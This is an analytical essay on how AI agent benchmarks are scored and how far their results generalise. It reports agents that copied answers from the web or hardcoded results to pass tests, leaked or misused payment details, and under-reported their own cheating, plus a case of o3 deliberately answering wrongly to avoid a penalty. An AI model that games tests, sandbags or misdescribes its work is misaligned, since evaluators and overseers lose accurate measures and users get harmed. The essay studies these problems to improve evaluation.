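Telling these explanations apart requires looking at what the agent did. HAL's search of its logs found eight cases in which an agent looked up a benchmark's answers online, as well as agents that wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. Eight cases are too few to change HAL's averages much, but the scores alone could not have shown that.

Logs also show how bad a failure was. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. HAL found agents booking flights with the wrong card, and Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Two agents with the same score could therefore pose very different risks to a company.

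Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks isn't enough, because designers can't anticipate every shortcut, especially as agents get better at finding them. This seems right, but it's a reason to both read logs and improve benchmarks, since a shortcut found in the logs stays open until someone changes the benchmark.

They also argue that reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations. That is plausible when a model does the reading, since the logs already exist. But HAL's 21,730 runs produced more than 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run, although much of that is probably the same history sent to the model again at each step. HAL searched 1,634 logs on three benchmarks, less than 8% of the total. The work is slow when people have to check the findings, and AISI says this checking delays its results.

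Models aren't very dependable at classifying failed runs, either. Shi and colleagues had two people sort 200 failed runs by type of failure. The two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.66. A model's agreement with the final human labels was 0.51, and the researchers then used that model to label 6,028 runs. Its labels are good enough to show which failures are common, but I wouldn't disqualify an agent based on one of them.

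Asking the agent what it did is even less reliable. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI's automated monitor may also miss some cheating, so AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Reading logs can reveal scores that are too low as well as too high. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a good result would bring a penalty. A grader would have recorded this as a lack of ability. They also report that overly strict limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's result on CORE-Bench by 17%, which helps explain why manual grading raised it so much.

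Even when an agent has clearly cheated, the evaluator can't tell from the log what it would have scored honestly. Finding out requires closing the shortcut and paying to run the task again. An evaluator who can check only a few runs should probably start with passes on tasks that nearly every other agent fails, because these include both the most impressive successes and the runs most likely to involve cheating.

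## What does success on the mix say about tasks outside it?

An agent may complete 70% of the tasks in each of the four kinds, with every pass confirmed in the logs. A company that wants to use it for bookkeeping, which none of the benchmarks covers, still has to decide whether those results are relevant. Their relevance depends on how the evaluators chose the tasks and how much the agent's developers had prepared for them.

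### From sampled tasks to the rest

A pollster can estimate the views of millions of voters from a thousand interviews because the pollster knows who the voters are and picks among them at random. Researchers can likewise use a benchmark to estimate an agent's success rate across a wider population of tasks if that population is described, the benchmark is a fair sample of it, and the developers did not prepare more for the sampled tasks than for the others. Under those conditions, an agent that completes 70 of 100 tasks probably has a success rate between 61% and 79% across the whole population.

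That range doesn't apply to bookkeeping unless bookkeeping was in the population. To draw conclusions about bookkeeping, an evaluator would have to treat the *kinds* of task as the sample, and four is a very small sample. If an agent would miss a target on a share $q$ of all kinds of digital work, its chance of meeting the target on four kinds drawn at random is $(1-q)^4$, which is still 5% when $q$ is 0.53. So by the usual 95% standard, a perfect record on four kinds can't rule out failure on half of all kinds. The upper limit on the share of kinds the agent would fail drops to 12% with a perfect record on 24 kinds, and to 5% with one on 55. Nobody drew the four kinds at random, so the actual evidence is weaker than this calculation assumes.

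In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) uses two terms from psychology. *Content validity* is whether a test covers the full range of what it is meant to measure, and *predictive validity* is whether its scores predict performance in real use. Hardy and colleagues' check against outside benchmarks doesn't establish predictive validity, because it compared test scores with other test scores.

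In a study Caban describes, Seshadri and colleagues replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. So a τ-bench score can mislead even about retail conversations if the real customers differ from the simulated ones.

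### Preparing for the test

Public benchmarks do worst on the condition about preparation. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes an early example from the programming contest site Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. Roig's benchmark changes the names, numbers and files in each task so that no model is given exactly the same test twice.

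Other evaluators keep most of their tasks private. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, collected 1,490 tasks from professional work and published 150 of them. They plan to move private tasks into the public set over time and replace tasks they retire.

These measures make it harder to memorise answers, but developers can still train on similar tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday requests to a personal assistant. Parsewave, one of the organisations behind that benchmark, has used the same method to write training tasks for leading AI labs. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of learning from experience, suggests training models on its own dataset.

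If a developer trains a model on thousands of airline conversations and it becomes good at them, an airline can rely on that skill. But the agent's score is then a worse guide to how it would do at an insurance company, because part of the score came from practice that the developer may not have repeated for insurance.

Sun and colleagues would welcome more of this practice. They argue that progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test that a program can grade, and they want such tests for finance, law and manufacturing. If they are right, agents will tend to be best at whatever the popular benchmarks cover, and scores on those benchmarks will overstate how well agents do elsewhere.

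### Can any set of tasks stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite set of tasks can measure general competence. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has one room for carrots, another for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

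Raji and colleagues find the same arbitrariness in benchmarks that researchers treat as general. For GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the creators gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues. They filtered these mainly for practical reasons, such as licensing and awkward formats, and kept eight or nine. The tasks were ones that colleagues found interesting, and no theory of what understanding a language involves guided the choice. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience".

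Evaluators picked all four kinds of agent task from existing benchmarks that a program or model could grade. Adding a fifth or a twentieth kind wouldn't answer the objection, because without a list of the kinds of task a complete test should include, nobody can tell how much is missing.

The objection seems right about the word "general", but it doesn't rule out narrower claims. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks in a stated context. For example, a good sample can support the claim "This agent resolves 70% of bug reports from popular Python projects". A claim can also cover a much wider range of tasks, as long as the evaluator states that range explicitly.

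Agent tests also have an advantage over GLUE, because one unchanged agent can attempt every task. Researchers usually trained a separate copy of a model for each GLUE task, so a good average didn't show that any one system could do them all. If the same agent both repairs software and rebooks flights, that is some reason to expect it to manage a third job, though nobody knows how strong a reason.

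#### Two attempts to state a range

Sun and colleagues started from the US government's list of occupations. They grouped jobs that use similar software and left out sectors whose main work isn't digital, which gave them 55 fields. They then used a model to help match other benchmarks to the same list. SWE-bench covers 5 fields, and 16 well-known benchmarks together leave 13 fields uncovered.

This describes a population well, but the sample isn't random. The tasks are projects that experts had already finished and could share, and reviewers rejected any whose result they couldn't check objectively. The part of the benchmark that covers every field has only 55 tasks, too few to measure an agent's ability in any one field.

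Koc and colleagues started from 10.5 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. A program sorted the requests into clusters by meaning, and the model GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest clusters. It judged 233 of these coherent and wrote a short scenario for each. Developers used the scenarios to build tasks with realistic files and apps.

ShellBench is therefore more closely linked to real demand than most benchmarks, but its scores don't estimate the share of real requests an agent would handle. The clustering dropped rare requests, reviewers considered difficulty when they chose tasks, and each task counts equally no matter how common the request behind it is. Outsiders can't check the link to real demand because the original requests are private.

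### What the four kinds leave out

The six benchmarks on the Open Agent Leaderboard let an agent work almost entirely in text, so they barely test vision or desktop control. Many office jobs need software with windows and menus. Sun and colleagues list such software as the main tool for 34% of their public tasks, though agents often avoided it and wrote scripts instead.

Models also still make elementary mistakes about images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI's gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, with its failures on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Across the 18 models tested, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models only answered questions,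 so the results don't show how often the same mistakes would spoil an agent's work.

None of the benchmarks in the mix involves moving anything in the physical world. The broader tests don't fill this gap, since Sun and colleagues excluded such work from the start.

**Learning over weeks.** An employee who has spent a month in a job knows the firm's files and habits, but evaluators usually start an agent on each task with no memory of earlier tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 series of five assignments, each series for one professional role. The agent keeps its notes between assignments and must pass each one to unlock the next.

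The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. The highest rate of finishing all five assignments in a series was 23.3%. These rates don't show that agents are bad at learning, because the assignments are also hard and one failure locks all the later ones. A clearer test would give two copies of an agent the same fourth assignment, one with notes from the first three and one without. Evaluators could run this test because the benchmark allows a series to start at any level. Even then, a series has only five assignments, far fewer than a month at work would involve.

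All four kinds of task have a result that a program can check, such as a passing test or a correct database. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They had agents carry out AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. Leading conferences also reject most papers by people, so a rejection alone proves little, but Kapoor and colleagues describe the verdict as unambiguous.

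Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report with similar results. The evaluation organisation METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is probably because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check for success. Developers can run millions of attempts at fixing code, but they can't quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. Evaluators need automatic grading for much the same reason. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on, so the mix probably overstates how well an agent would do at work that depends on judgement.

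Making a task gradable can also remove the need for judgement. Sun and colleagues wouldn't accept "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task, because nobody could check the result objectively. They prefer asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the copy with the original. This task is long and difficult, but it doesn't require the agent to decide what would make a good game.

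### Small changes to familiar tasks

The nearest tasks outside a benchmark are its own tasks, run again or slightly altered. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models this way on two benchmarks. They ran each task several times and found the agent's success rate on it, $\hat p_t$. Consistency over $T$ tasks is then

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

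An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a consistency of 1. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task has a consistency of 0, although both agents average 50%.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded instructions (for example, "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription"), changed the format of the data that tools returned, and made some tools fail. They measured how much of its original accuracy each agent kept. Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

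The consistency formula may explain some of that. It gives 0.64 both to an agent that solves every task 10% of the time and to one that solves every task 90% of the time, because it scores reliable failure as highly as reliable success. An agent could therefore improve from 10% to 90% without becoming more consistent by this measure. The tests with rewording and broken tools don't have this problem. For a company choosing an agent, $\text{pass}^k$ is more useful than the consistency formula because it counts only repeated success.

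#### Corrections and unclear replies

In AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues changed the information an agent had during a task. In the ordinary version, the agent has the right information from the start. In the altered version, one piece is out of date, and the agent receives a correction when it first uses that piece. The correct final result is the same in both versions.

Fifteen models each tried 24 tasks, which gives 360 pairs of model and task. The models succeeded in 129 of these in the ordinary version. In the altered version, 52 of those successes became failures and 20 failures became successes. That is a large net loss of 32 successes, about a quarter of the original total. Each model tried each version only once, so some of the changes are luck. But luck should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the net loss suggests that the corrections made the tasks harder.

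The effect of corrections depended heavily on the task. Two finance tasks and a research task accounted for 19 of the 52 losses and none of the gains. The three software tasks had seven gains and one loss. An evaluator who tested corrections only on software would have concluded that they do no harm.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how models perform when the system's reply doesn't make clear whether an action, such as a booking, went through. They used the 12 tasks that require changing records. With clear replies, the models succeeded in 70 of 180 attempts. With unclear replies, they succeeded in 67 of 180 when the action had gone through, but in only 14 of 180 when it hadn't.

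The sensible response to the unclear reply is to look up the record and repeat the action only if necessary. In 235 of the 310 attempts where the reply appeared, the agent neither looked up the record nor repeated the action successfully. The two strongest models had each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with clear replies but succeeded in only about half of their attempts with unclear ones, so an agent's score on ordinary tasks did little to predict this weakness. All 15 models are small enough to run on a single computer, and larger ones may cope better.

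### Different kinds of work

ShellBench gives an agent a short request and a folder that typically holds 188 files, many of them outdated or contradictory. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms a private event there that evening. Another restaurant has a suitable table, but at a more distant branch.

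*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reported 53,100 runs with 12 models at the benchmark's launch. The December version of the paper covers 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five harnesses. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, 62.5%, and completed 48.8% of the tasks on all three attempts. The highest score at any one setting was 66.4%, from GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort.

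These figures depend a lot on the grading rule, which requires an agent to meet every criterion. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because the answer didn't name the files it relied on, which the request required. Someone who just wants a good restaurant would count most of these attempts as successes. But 11% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion broke a safety criterion, and a benchmark that checked only correctness would have passed them.

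GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that came third in the ranking, also grades most of the tasks. Koc and colleagues asked human reviewers to check a sample of its decisions, and the reviewers agreed with 90% of them. The reviewers confirmed 64 of the 80 failures it had recorded, so some attempts probably deserved a better result.

The harness results are more encouraging for general-purpose agents. Claude Code and Codex were built for programming, while OpenClaw was built as a personal assistant. On these everyday tasks, the 18 models that ran in every harness averaged 42.4% in Claude Code, 42.2% in Codex and 43.0% in OpenClaw. The coding harnesses therefore did almost as well as OpenClaw outside programming, at least on work an agent can do with files and commands.

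Other new tests cover more subjects. For OmniaBench, Shen and colleagues used app stores, product documents and lists of industries to define 354 narrow domains. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* has tasks from 11 professional fields, including law, chip design and biology. The table shows the best result on each test.

| Test | Range of work | Tasks in total | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | Everyday requests to an assistant | 100 | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
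| OmniaBench | 354 consumer and business domains | 1,431 | 58.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 fields of digital professional work | 1,490 | 24.0% (GPT-5.5 in Codex) |
| GDPx | 11 professional fields | 206 | 12.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The results come from different models and grading rules, so they don't show that one field is harder than another. The number of domains can also give a false impression of variety. Every OmniaBench task has its own subject, but the agent always acts by sending messages and calling tools in a simulated system. The Open Agent Leaderboard has far fewer subjects, but its tasks differ more in what the agent has to do.

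Agents' Last Exam shows that an agent can score well on a familiar benchmark and much lower on other tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but fully completed only 24% of the exam's professional tasks. No agent completed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest group. These are mid-2026 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

Trouble with desktop software doesn't explain the drop, because the same agent completed only 23.3% of the tasks that don't need a desktop. Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of another agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They attribute these failures to a lack of specialist knowledge. An agent can operate a computer well without knowing how an engineer or an accountant would do the job.

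Rankings carry over better than scores do. Nine models have published results on both ShellBench and GDPx, and 26 of the 36 pairs rank in the same order on both. The rank correlation is about 0.7, close to what Epoch AI found for benchmarks in different categories. There are still large exceptions. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, came first of the nine on GDPx and fifth on ShellBench. Someone who had seen only the ShellBench results could have guessed roughly which models would do well at law and chip design, but could not have guessed that the best of them would score 12%.
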